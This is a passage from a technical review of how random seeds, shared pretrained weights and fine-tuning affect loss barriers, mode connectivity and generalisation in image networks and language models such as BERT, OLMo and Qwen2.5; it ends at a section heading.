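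When a larger network has room for more complicated solutions, training can need a much stronger bias toward simplicity to find a simple one as often. As a made-up example, suppose a network can fit its data with one simple solution or with any of 1,000 complicated ones, each ten steps more complex. If each step halves the chance that training finds a given solution, each complicated one is 1,024 times less likely than the simple one. Together they are almost as likely as the simple one, so training finds the simple one about half the time. Now suppose a larger network has a million complicated solutions. With the same bias, training finds the simple one about one time in a thousand. If the bias doubles in strength, so that each step divides the chance by four, training again finds the simple one about half the time.

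The meaning of "simple" is also unclear here. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep networks minimise any precise kind of complexity, and if so, which kind. If a colour detector and a shape detector were equally simple, even a very strong preference for simplicity would leave both reachable.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Neither averaging nor simplicity favours the solution the developers wanted. Suppose again that the signal for red has strength 2, and that the developers meant thneebs to be defined by their shape. In the network that averages *n* units, colour contributes 0.8 + 0.4*c*₀ − 0.8*s*₀ to the final output, where *c*₀ and *s*₀ are the average starting weights for colour and shape. Both averages approach zero as the network widens, so in the limit the output for a red object of the wrong shape is 0.8 for every seed. If an output above 0.5 counts as a thneeb,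 all of these networks misclassify the object.

Narrow networks sometimes learn to rely mainly on shape, which is the right solution. With four units and normally distributed starting weights of variance 1, about a quarter of runs do so, and colour's share has a standard deviation of 0.45. At width 256, the standard deviation is 0.056, and fewer than one run in ten million relies mainly on shape. A developer who trained a dozen of the wide networks would almost certainly see them all give the same wrong answer about red objects of the wrong shape. A dozen narrow networks would probably disagree about those objects, and the developer might then realise that the training pictures were ambiguous.

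## What fine-tuned models inherit from a shared pretrained start

In wide networks, the seed matters less because random differences between units cancel. Fine-tuned networks have a more direct source of similarity, since every run from the same pretrained model starts with identical weights. To study how much of that common start survives, researchers have mainly checked whether the finished networks share a basin.

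### Loss barriers

Take two trained networks of the same design, with weights *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, and blend them weight by weight. The blend *αθ*₁ + (1 − *α*)*θ*₂ is the second network when *α* = 0 and the first when *α* = 1. If ℓ is the loss, the loss barrier is

max over *α* from 0 to 1 of [ ℓ(*αθ*₁ + (1 − *α*)*θ*₂) − *α*ℓ(*θ*₁) − (1 − *α*)ℓ(*θ*₂) ].

Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.10 and 0.20, and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.45. Interpolating between the two networks' losses gives 0.15 at the halfway point, so the blend's loss is 0.30 higher than the interpolated value. If no other blend exceeds its own interpolated value by more than that, the barrier is 0.30. Kwok and colleagues estimate the barrier from 11 evenly spaced values of *α*.

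Some researchers subtract the plain average of the two end losses instead, as in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026). The two versions agree when the end losses are equal. But if the loss rises linearly from 0.10 at one end to 0.30 at the other, the first version gives a barrier of zero and the second gives 0.10.

Inside a bowl-shaped (convex) basin, the loss along a straight line between two networks never rises above the linear interpolation of their losses. A positive barrier therefore means that the two networks don't share such a basin. Researchers usually also assume the converse, that networks with a barrier near zero are in the same basin. They use straight lines because curved low-loss paths connect almost any two trained networks, so allowing curves would put nearly all of them in one basin. Two networks with a low-loss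 straight line between them have linear mode connectivity.

A barrier can separate networks that differ only in the order of their units. Blending the XOR difference network halfway with a copy whose two hidden units are swapped makes all the incoming weights zero, so the output is 0 in all four cases. That is wrong in two of them, so the mean squared loss and the barrier are both 0.5. Conversely, the thneeb networks with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) disagree about red objects of the wrong shape but have no barrier between them, because the weights in every blend add up to 1.

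### Barriers and shared mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) conjecture that if a barrier remains between two networks after accounting for reordered units and similar symmetries, the networks must use different mechanisms. They call two networks mechanistically similar if they are insensitive to the same changes in the input, such as a new background behind an object. They show that the conjecture holds for a simplified network with one hidden layer and test it on larger image networks.

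For these tests, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each photograph, whose position gave away the label. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the box, while networks trained on plain photographs ignored it. They could find a simple curved low-loss path between the two kinds of network but no straight one, even after matching the units. They don't claim that networks without a barrier between them must share a mechanism, and the thneeb networks show why.

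The researchers also fine-tuned the box-reliant networks on 2,500 plain photographs. In one version, 60% of the original training pictures had carried a box. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate (small steps), these networks labelled about 76% of plain photographs correctly. But when the researchers put a box on a photograph of something else, the networks still chose the box's label 90% of the time. Testing only on plain photographs would have missed this inherited shortcut. In related experiments, a large learning rate did change the mechanism, and a barrier then appeared between the network before and after fine-tuning.

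### Fine-tuned image networks

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) gave the best-known evidence that fine-tuned networks share a basin. They took copies of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned them to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, or to recognise 345 kinds of object in photographs, clip art or quick drawings. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the same tasks from random weights. Each task had 50,000 training images.

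"What is being transferred in transfer learning?" found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned on the same task, but clear barriers between two networks trained from scratch. Some interpolations between the fine-tuned networks' weights performed slightly better than either network. This was also true when one network was trained on photographs and the other on clip art.

The fine-tuned pairs were more alike in other ways too:

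| Comparison | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights, clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Distance between weights, X-rays | 200 | 255 |
| Similarity of representations in an early layer, X-rays (1 = identical) | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of representations in a late layer, X-rays | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Cases where only one network was right, X-rays | 13,093 | 16,207 |
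| Cases where both were wrong, X-rays | 25,183 | 24,363 |
| Cases where only one network was right, clip art | 1,203 | 1,631 |
| Cases where both were wrong, clip art | 3,165 | 5,359 |

Some of this closeness follows from starting at the same weights and staying near them. The fine-tuned clip-art networks ended about 157 from the pretrained weights, so two of them could be at most about 314 apart, while the networks trained from scratch were 822 apart.

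The clip-art mistakes are also weaker evidence than they seem. The fine-tuned networks were much more accurate on clip art than the networks trained from scratch (74% against 58%), so they had fewer chances to disagree. About 16% of each fine-tuned network's mistakes were on images that the other fine-tuned network got right, compared with about 13% for the networks trained from scratch. By that measure, the fine-tuned pair's mistakes overlapped slightly less.

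The X-ray comparison is fairer because the two pairs made almost the same total number of mistakes. The fine-tuned pair disagreed in 19% fewer cases, so pretraining made the networks' mistakes more alike at similar accuracy. That change is still modest compared with the change in early-layer representations. All these test images were also of the same kind as the training images.

### The spawn-and-perturb experiment

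Neyshabur and colleagues let many random details differ between runs. In the experiment where changing a single weight separated two networks, Kwok and colleagues removed all the other differences:

1. They trained a network to a chosen point, starting from either random or pretrained weights.
2. They made a copy and changed its weights slightly, using either random noise or the step that one extra batch of data would have caused. They scaled the change relative to the size of the network's original random weights.
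3. They trained the original and the copy on the same data in the same order, with the same random alterations to the images and with fully repeatable arithmetic. Without the change in step 2, the two would have finished exactly identical.
4. They measured the barrier between the finished networks, the distance between their weights and the similarity of their representations.

In ResNet-20, a small image network trained from scratch, a 0.01% change at the start of training led to a large barrier. The single-weight change was even smaller, below the rounding noise in ordinary computer hardware. Such changes had much less effect after the first 0.5% of training. After the halfway point, only a change of about 10% produced any barrier.

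Reordering the units to match did not lower these barriers. Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar representations, so Kwok and colleagues think the runs learned different functions rather than the same function with its units in a different order. They acknowledge that a better matching method might remove some barriers.

Of the variants tested, networks with fewer, wider layers and a similar number of weights were the most stable. This fits the idea that randomness averages out across width, but the experiment changed width and depth together, so it can't show how much width contributed. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training also helped, but even combining the two measures did not eliminate barriers when the change came at the very start.

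Pretrained image networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks trained from scratch. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on a set of small photographs with 100 possible labels, then fine-tuned it on a similar set with ten. When fine-tuning started from weights saved late in pretraining, a 1% change at the beginning left a barrier of 0.00, to two decimal places, between the two runs. That change was a hundred times larger than one that reliably separated networks trained from scratch. The finished networks' weights were still about 40 apart, and nearly as far apart when the initial change was a thousand times smaller, so the two runs reached different points in one basin. Fine-tuning from weights saved very early in pretraining behaved more like training from scratch.

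### When longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable

The language models did not follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a BERT model with published checkpoints, on five tasks after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The fully pretrained model led to the largest barriers on two of the tasks: judging whether a sentence answers a question, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

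They found the same with OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, which they fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They started from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the later checkpoints gave higher barriers. There was a hint of the effect in image transformers too. A model with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as those of a model of the same size without it.

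These results average only two runs per setting, and all the models are small by 2026 standards. But BERT and OLMo are closer to frontier models than ResNets are, so the stability of fine-tuned image networks is weak evidence about frontier fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues note that other researchers have also found fine-tuned language models that generalise differently and have barriers between them.

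Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may overfit the model to its pretraining data and make it brittle. This is possible, since MultiBERT passed through its data about 100 times, but their evidence is weak. They cite accuracy before fine-tuning, when the fully pretrained model scored 44% and 47% on the two tasks and the earlier checkpoints scored 52% to 54%. Both tasks have two possible answers, so all of these scores are close to chance. After fine-tuning, the fully pretrained model was the most accurate on both tasks.

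Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) propose a different cause in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They found that after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses), OLMo-1B did over 2% worse on several tests when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. They also added the same amount of random noise to the weights of much smaller models at different stages of pretraining, and the noise damaged predictions more the longer a model had been pretrained. They attribute the drop in performance to this growing sensitivity, not to overfitting. They did not see the drop in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so larger models may avoid it or may only reach it later.

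Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the sensitivity to how developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. Lowering it leaves the model in a sharper region, where the loss rises more steeply as the weights move, and fine-tuning then erases more of what the model knew.

Both papers study lost abilities, not differences between runs. Still, if a given change in the weights does more damage after long pretraining, the same distance between two fine-tuned models could produce a higher barrier. That would explain the results of Kwok and colleagues without overfitting, but confirming it would require measuring sensitivity and barriers in the same models.

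Language models can also be sensitive to tiny changes well after the start of pretraining. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made such changes to copies of a model with 77 million weights during a 5,000-step run. After a change at step 2,000 and 200 more steps of training, the original and the copy disagreed about the most likely next token 36% of the time, though their average losses were nearly the same. After a change at step 4,000, they disagreed only 1–1.5% of the time, even 1,000 steps later. Many of the disagreements came where the model was nearly undecided between tokens, which is why they barely affected the loss.

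In a similar test on a pretrained OLMo model with 1.5 billion weights, the two copies disagreed about 2.3% of the time. That model was larger and had trained for much longer, but its data and training recipe differed too. The disagreements added up over whole answers, and after 1,000 steps only 64% of the generated texts were identical.

### Cognitive biases

A barrier is an indirect measure, so it helps to look at behaviour as well. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether language models get their cognitive biases from pretraining or from instruction tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three seeds for each combination, which gave twelve models.

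They tested the models for 32 biases by comparing answers to pairs of prompts. To test for anchoring, for example, one prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, and the 32 scores describe a model's pattern of biases.

Models from the same pretrained start had more similar patterns than models that shared only their instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models both ways and scored each grouping's fit on a standard measure that runs from −1 to 1. Grouping by pretrained start scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groupings scored 0.014. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without knowing their origins reproduced the split by pretrained model with two exceptions.

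The low scores mean that even the better grouping was loose. The fine-tuning seed also mattered, since some biases nearly vanished with one seed and were much stronger with another. Bias scores averaged over seeds partly matched those of the original developers' fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The pretrained start therefore seems to influence the direction of a model's biases, while the exact scores vary from run to run.

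OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and pretraining data, so the experiment can't show which of these causes the difference in biases. Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and may keep models closer to their starting weights. But they found the same grouping in fully fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

### A good region or any shared start

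Fine-tuned models might resemble each other because pretraining leads to a particularly good region of the weight space, where different runs find similar solutions. Or they might be similar because they share a starting point, good or bad, and fine-tuning doesn't move the weights far from it. If the first explanation is right, models from separate pretraining runs might also resemble each other. If the second is right, each pretraining run would produce its own family of similar models.

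A shared start does not remove the loss barrier between two trained networks when the starting weights are random. Neyshabur and colleagues trained pairs of networks from identical random weights and found barriers only slightly lower than those between networks with different starts. The single-weight experiment is a stricter test because the data order was also identical.

A shared start can keep runs linearly connected even without broad pretraining. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Frankle and colleagues in which copies of a network shared only the early part of their training on a task, then continued on the same data in different orders. Loss stayed low along the straight line between their final weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists shared early training and matching up the units as the two usual conditions for linear mode connectivity.

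What a network learned in pretraining also seems to matter. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) trained ResNet-18 on small photographs from different starting weights. Pretraining on ImageNet removed barriers, while pretraining on randomly labelled images raised them. This favours the first explanation, but they measured the barrier between the start and end of one run, not between two finished runs. They also used an initial learning rate a hundred times smaller for the ImageNet-pretrained networks than for networks trained from scratch, which may explain some of the difference.

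How much the starting point matters depends heavily on the training recipe. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* varied the overall size of an image network's random starting weights. With plain SGD and a low learning rate, test accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst sizes, though all the networks fitted their training data. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the gap was 4.3 points. With SGD at a higher learning rate and with a penalty on large weights, the gap was 0.3 points.

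The learning rate also matters in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues compared models at the same fine-tuning loss and found that those trained with higher learning rates had moved further from the pretrained model's representations. Lower learning rates thus help preserve what the model learned in pretraining, whether or not it is desirable. The networks that had learned to rely on boxes kept that shortcut, even though they were in a good region as judged by their loss on plain photographs.

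Both explanations can be partly right. Some useful training seems necessary before a shared start leads runs to similar solutions, and gentle fine-tuning then preserves much of what the model learned. But almost all of this evidence comes from runs that shared one pretrained model, or from pretrained models that differed in much more than their seed. A developer who fine-tunes one model ten times and gets ten matching results has still tested only one pretraining seed.

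## How differently fine-tuned models behave on unfamiliar inputs

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model can score almost identically on familiar inputs but very differently on unfamiliar ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small added layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

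The training data, MNLI, consist of labelled sentence pairs. In one pair, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". On new pairs of the same kind, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 test pairs wrong.

### The doctor and the lawyer

Models trained on MNLI tend to assume that a second sentence follows from the first if it uses only words from the first. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that includes many where shortcuts like this give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", even though the words are the same.

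On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so a copy that scored 0% had followed the shortcut every time. The best copy partly accounted for word order but still got about a third of the pairs wrong.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many low points that are about equally attractive, so small random differences determine where a run ends up. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured the loss along straight lines between the same 100 copies and grouped copies that had no large rise in loss between them.

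The copies fell into two clusters, one of 88 and one of 12. On HANS pairs that reuse words in a misleading way, including the swapped pairs, the larger cluster averaged 30% and the smaller one 10%. Neither cluster had learned the right rule. The smaller one treated sentences as unordered collections of words. The larger one made more use of sentence structure, but often through another shortcut, such as concluding from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept, a mistake that copies in the smaller cluster tended to avoid.

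These language models ended up in two basins after fine-tuning from a shared start, whereas the image networks of Neyshabur and colleagues ended up in one. Reordered units don't seem to explain the barriers between the two basins, because an algorithm for matching units found nothing to reorder. More training might not bring all the models into one basin. When Juneja and colleagues followed 100 copies learning to recognise duplicate questions, some copies near the edge of the worse cluster moved towards the better one, but copies near its centre settled further into it.

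Models within the same basin can also behave differently. We calculate from the clusters' sizes, averages and spreads that cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in accuracy on the misleading word-overlap pairs. Most of the rest is variation within the larger cluster, where the standard deviation is 11 percentage points. The clusters matter less on other tasks. On unfamiliar question pairs, their average scores were 0.436 and 0.424 out of 1. Among 48 copies trained to recognise grammatical sentences, only one had substantial barriers to the others, and it did best on unfamiliar sentences.

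The pretrained model and the fine-tuning recipe both affect this clustering. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer with a slightly different objective. Its fine-tuned copies did better on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large. With BERT, Juneja and colleagues removed most of the clustering by training the added layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. When everything else is frozen, the loss for that layer has a single lowest region, so different runs begin full fine-tuning with similar weights.

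Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network the copies diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst of McCoy's copies on the word-overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. When the join was in the first three-quarters of the network, the combined model labelled familiar pairs about as well as the original copies did. When it was later, accuracy dropped sharply if the join combined a good copy with a bad one, but hardly at all if both were from the same group. The copies therefore seem to process inputs similarly through most of the network and differ in how the last layers use the result.

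### Variation that a larger test set would not remove

Fine-tuning results can depend more on the random seed in a larger model. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) fine-tuned BERT-Base (12 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers) 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task that requires judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The standard deviation of test accuracy across runs was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for BERT-Large.

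Part of this variation is luck, because a copy may get more of the borderline test examples right without being any better on a fresh set. Jordan wanted to estimate the distribution-wise standard deviation, which is how much accuracy would vary between runs if the test set were unlimited.

Suppose the test set has *n* examples and a share *εᵢ* of runs gets example *i* wrong. If mistakes on different examples were independent, the error rate would vary between runs with variance (1/*n*²) Σ *εᵢ*(1 − *εᵢ*), like an average of biased coin flips. If the observed variance *V* is larger, some runs must be better than others across many examples. Jordan's estimate of the distribution-wise variance is

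*σ*² = *n*/(*n* − 1) × [*V* − (1/*n*²) Σ *εᵢ*(1 − *εᵢ*)].

Suppose a test has two examples, and half the runs get each one wrong. If the mistakes were independent, the error rate would have a variance of 0.125 across runs. If we observe that variance, the estimate is zero. But if the same runs get both examples wrong, every run has an error rate of 0 or 1, so the variance is 0.25. The excess is 0.125, and multiplying it by 2/(2 − 1) gives an estimate of 0.25, the variance we would expect if half the runs always fail and half always succeed.

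The estimated distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.21 percentage points for BERT-Base and 2.08 for BERT-Large, so BERT-Large's variance was about 100 times as large. Subtracting these variances from the observed ones leaves a standard deviation of about 0.8 points from luck for both models. So almost all of the difference in variance between the models came from some BERT-Large runs being better overall than others.

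This measure does not count solutions, since it would be zero if half the runs learned to detect colour and half learned to detect shape but both kinds were equally accurate. MRPC's test examples also resemble its training examples, so the result is not direct evidence about unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment, Jordan applied the measure to such inputs, using 1,000 image networks trained from random weights. Their distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

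### Failed runs and rival solutions

BERT-Large may have varied more because some of its runs failed to learn the task. Jordan describes the BERT-Large runs as having "pathological instability", with test accuracies that could differ by more than 15 points. A failed run also does badly on the training data, so it is outside the compatible set.

A few failed runs would be enough to produce the whole result. If 2% of runs scored 15 points below the others, which all scored the same, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points. Jordan cites earlier work recommending that developers raise the learning rate gradually at the start, train for longer at a lower rate, and use a correction built into the Adam training method. Jordan's runs started at the maximum learning rate and made only three passes through 3,668 examples. Jordan did not test whether the recommended changes would close the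 gap.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) give some support to this explanation in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has the same basic design as BERT-Large, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On MRPC, its accuracy averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. For tasks with two labels, Jordan derives that the variance due to luck is roughly the error rate divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of test examples. With about 400 examples, that gives a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so luck alone could account for all the variation in RoBERTa-large. Five seeds could easily miss a rare failure, but the result shows that a model of this size need not vary as much as BERT-Large did.

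Results on other tasks in the same study look more like failed training. On one version of RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18 points. Three runs at 85% and two at chance (50%) would give almost the same mean and standard deviation. The model averaged 84% on a version of RTE from a different benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often two runs gave the same answer to the same question. On a large set of question pairs, accuracy averaged 92.0% with a standard deviation of only 0.07 points, yet two runs agreed on just 96% of answers. On COPA, a small test of cause and effect with two options per question, runs agreed only 67.6% of the time.

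### Changing the size of the model

A cleaner comparison would vary model size and keep the training recipe fixed. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) came close to this. They pretrained BERT models in five sizes, from 4 layers of width 256 to 24 layers of width 1,024, with ten seeds per size, and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times.

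On MNLI, the standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.2 or 0.3 points at every size, so the largest model was no less stable than the smallest. Since MNLI has far more training examples than MRPC, this again suggests that BERT-Large was unstable on MRPC because it was hard to train on little data.

Two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model gave different answers on 7.2% of test pairs at the smallest size and 8.6% at the largest. Disagreement rose slightly even though the average error rate fell from about 26% to 16% over the same range, which left less room for disagreement. The fine-tuning seed also mattered more for larger models on the other tasks tested.

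This is consistent with the argument that randomness averages out in wide networks, because that argument concerns differences in starting weights, and fine-tuned copies share nearly all of theirs. Much of the remaining randomness comes from the order of the data, which extra width does not average out. The BERT models also differed in both depth and width.

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 vary only the size of a pretrained model and compare many seeds. The closest is in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, where Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with random weights. They trained 80 copies of each model on 90% news text and 10% multiple-choice questions. The copies of the smaller model split into two groups. One group scored near 0% on new questions because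 it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All copies of the larger model scored around 25% or higher.

The larger model was also trained for five passes through its data instead of two, so size may not fully explain the difference. When the share of multiple-choice questions was smaller, the larger model's copies also split into two groups. The smaller model's copies stopped splitting when the share rose above 20%. A larger model may therefore need less data before every seed learns a skill, but whether a copy learns it can still depend on the seed when the data are scarce enough.

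Zhao and colleagues controlled size more strictly in small transformers trained from random weights. They trained these networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. Once the networks had enough layers, or enough attention units per layer, runs with some random seeds suddenly began to succeed while others still failed. At larger sizes, the share of successful runs rose gradually until most succeeded.

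Here variety among runs first increased with model size and then decreased. If we count success and failure as two solutions, the effective number of solutions is 1 when every run fails, 2 when half succeed and about 1.2 when 90% succeed. Adding capacity therefore makes runs less alike until the model reaches the size at which about half of them succeed, and more alike after that. A model can be past that size for one skill and well short of it for another.

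For ordinary fine-tuning, *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) covers a much wider range of sizes. It fine-tunes OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion weights on RTE, using ten seeds, and tests them on HANS. But each seed selects a different small set of training examples, so differences between runs reflect the data as well as the randomness of training.

### Seeds in larger and newer models

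Seed effects still appear in current models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 35 billion weights (about 4 billion active per token) to reason in Greek. They trained one version three times, changing only the seed. On 1,000 Greek questions about mathematics, common sense and logic, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

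All three models reasoned in Greek, typically for 132 to 152 words. But the lowest-scoring model left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The logic questions asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, mostly because the model answered "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two labels did not change, so the seed seems to have affected when the model gave a definite answer, not its general ability to reason.

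Three runs are too few to measure the spread well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They also did not repeat the comparison on a smaller version of the same model, so their result shows that a large model can vary, but not whether it varies more or less than a small one.

The seed can affect safety-related behaviour too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on ordinary instructions, after excluding any that concerned safety. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply more often in every combination of model and data, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of the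 requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap may come from randomness in generating the answers. The two model families differ in more than size, so comparing them would not show the effect of scale.

### What the shared start settles

A shared start makes some behaviour on unfamiliar inputs very consistent, including some of the mistakes. McCoy and colleagues' results for different kinds of sentence show how uneven the effect is:

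| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? | Lowest accuracy among 100 copies | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 99% | 100% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | No | 0% | 4% |
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% | 66% |
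| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | No | 4% | 76% |

All 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT handled the first kind of pair well, but the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer there. Every copy failed almost completely on the second kind, which uses passive sentences. On the last two kinds, accuracy varied by more than 65 percentage points depending on the seed.

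As with colour and shape, the likely reason is that some features are easier to use than others, in this case after pretraining. Runs agree when one feature is much easier to use and can split when two are about equally easy. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the features available after pretraining may influence which basin a run reaches, but they did not test this.

On this evidence, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model mostly share their overall accuracy on familiar inputs, if training succeeds, as well as much of their early processing and any strong habits that fine-tuning does not correct. They can differ more when the pretrained model can use several rules about equally well and fine-tuning does little or nothing to favor one of them. Larger models may learn particular skills more reliably, but no experiment has yet shown that fewer of these choices between rules depend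 on the random seed when larger models are fine-tuned.

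## How many different solutions lie close to pretrained weights

Fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short way from its pretrained weights, so the variety of solutions it reaches depends partly on which solutions lie nearby. Researchers can sample nearby weights without training by adding a small random number to every weight, testing the altered model, and repeating with new random numbers. The standard deviation of these numbers, σ, measures the size of the noise.

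Two groups randomly changed the pretrained weights of the same family of language models, and their findings seem to conflict. One found that larger models can undergo larger random changes with little loss in performance. The other found that random changes improve larger models more often, and in more varied ways.

### Typical and worst directions

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved models step by step along a random direction in weight space, testing general knowledge, school mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests at each step. Scores stayed nearly constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, kept its mathematics score of 84% up to a noise level of σ = 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 88% without noise to 80% at σ = 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero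 at 0.006.

Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin, though they don't test it with straight lines between trained networks. Across six sizes of Qwen2.5, larger models had wider basins. The smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, hardly had one, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's.

Longer pretraining may not have the same effect as greater model size. Chen and colleagues saw a small model's basin widen throughout pretraining, but Springer and colleagues found that noise damaged small models more the longer they had been pretrained.

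The flatness also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used a measure based on probabilities instead, the landscape curved smoothly. Inside the basin, the wording of responses often changed while the final answer stayed correct. The basin therefore contains many networks that produce different outputs but get the same score.

Different random directions gave nearly identical curves, so Chen and colleagues treat them as typical. They also used gradients to search for the most harmful direction, and every score collapsed at the smallest step they tested along it. Both results can hold because a random direction in a very large space is nearly perpendicular to any particular one. Noise with σ = 0.001 moves a 7-billion-weight model a total distance of about 84 (σ times the square root of the number of weights), but only about 0.001 along any single direction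 chosen in advance.

Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for ten steps on harmful requests, then moved the weights further in the same direction. The model soon stopped refusing such requests, while its other scores held up. A direction computed from examples of insecure code also damaged safety sooner than one computed from secure code, with little difference in general knowledge. Models with similar abilities but different safety behaviour can therefore lie close together, even though adding random noise to the weights rarely produces them.

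### How much damage fine-tuning can do

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from fine-tuning in any direction, including the worst. Let *p* be a model's average score, between 0 and 1, when noise of size σ is added to its weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance *d*, the new average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof works because averaging over noise smooths out cliffs. Two nearby models with noise added have largely overlapping distributions of weights, so their average scores can't differ much.

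Suppose *p* = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score is then about 0.61 after a move of 0.003 and about 0.02 after a move of 0.01. Fine-tuning moves the weights much further. One pass through Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, moved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.25 at a low learning rate and 3.14 at a higher one. The guaranteed score is effectively zero at both distances.

The bound is so loose because it allows for the weights moving entirely in the worst direction. Random noise of size 0.003 moves the same model a distance of about 251, and most of the fine-tuned models that Chen and colleagues measured were closer to their starting points than that. One exception, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek trained on a stronger model's outputs, was 359 away. A wider basin improves the guarantee, but the guarantee only limits how much performance is lost, not how differently the model behaves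 on unfamiliar inputs.

### Counting improvements

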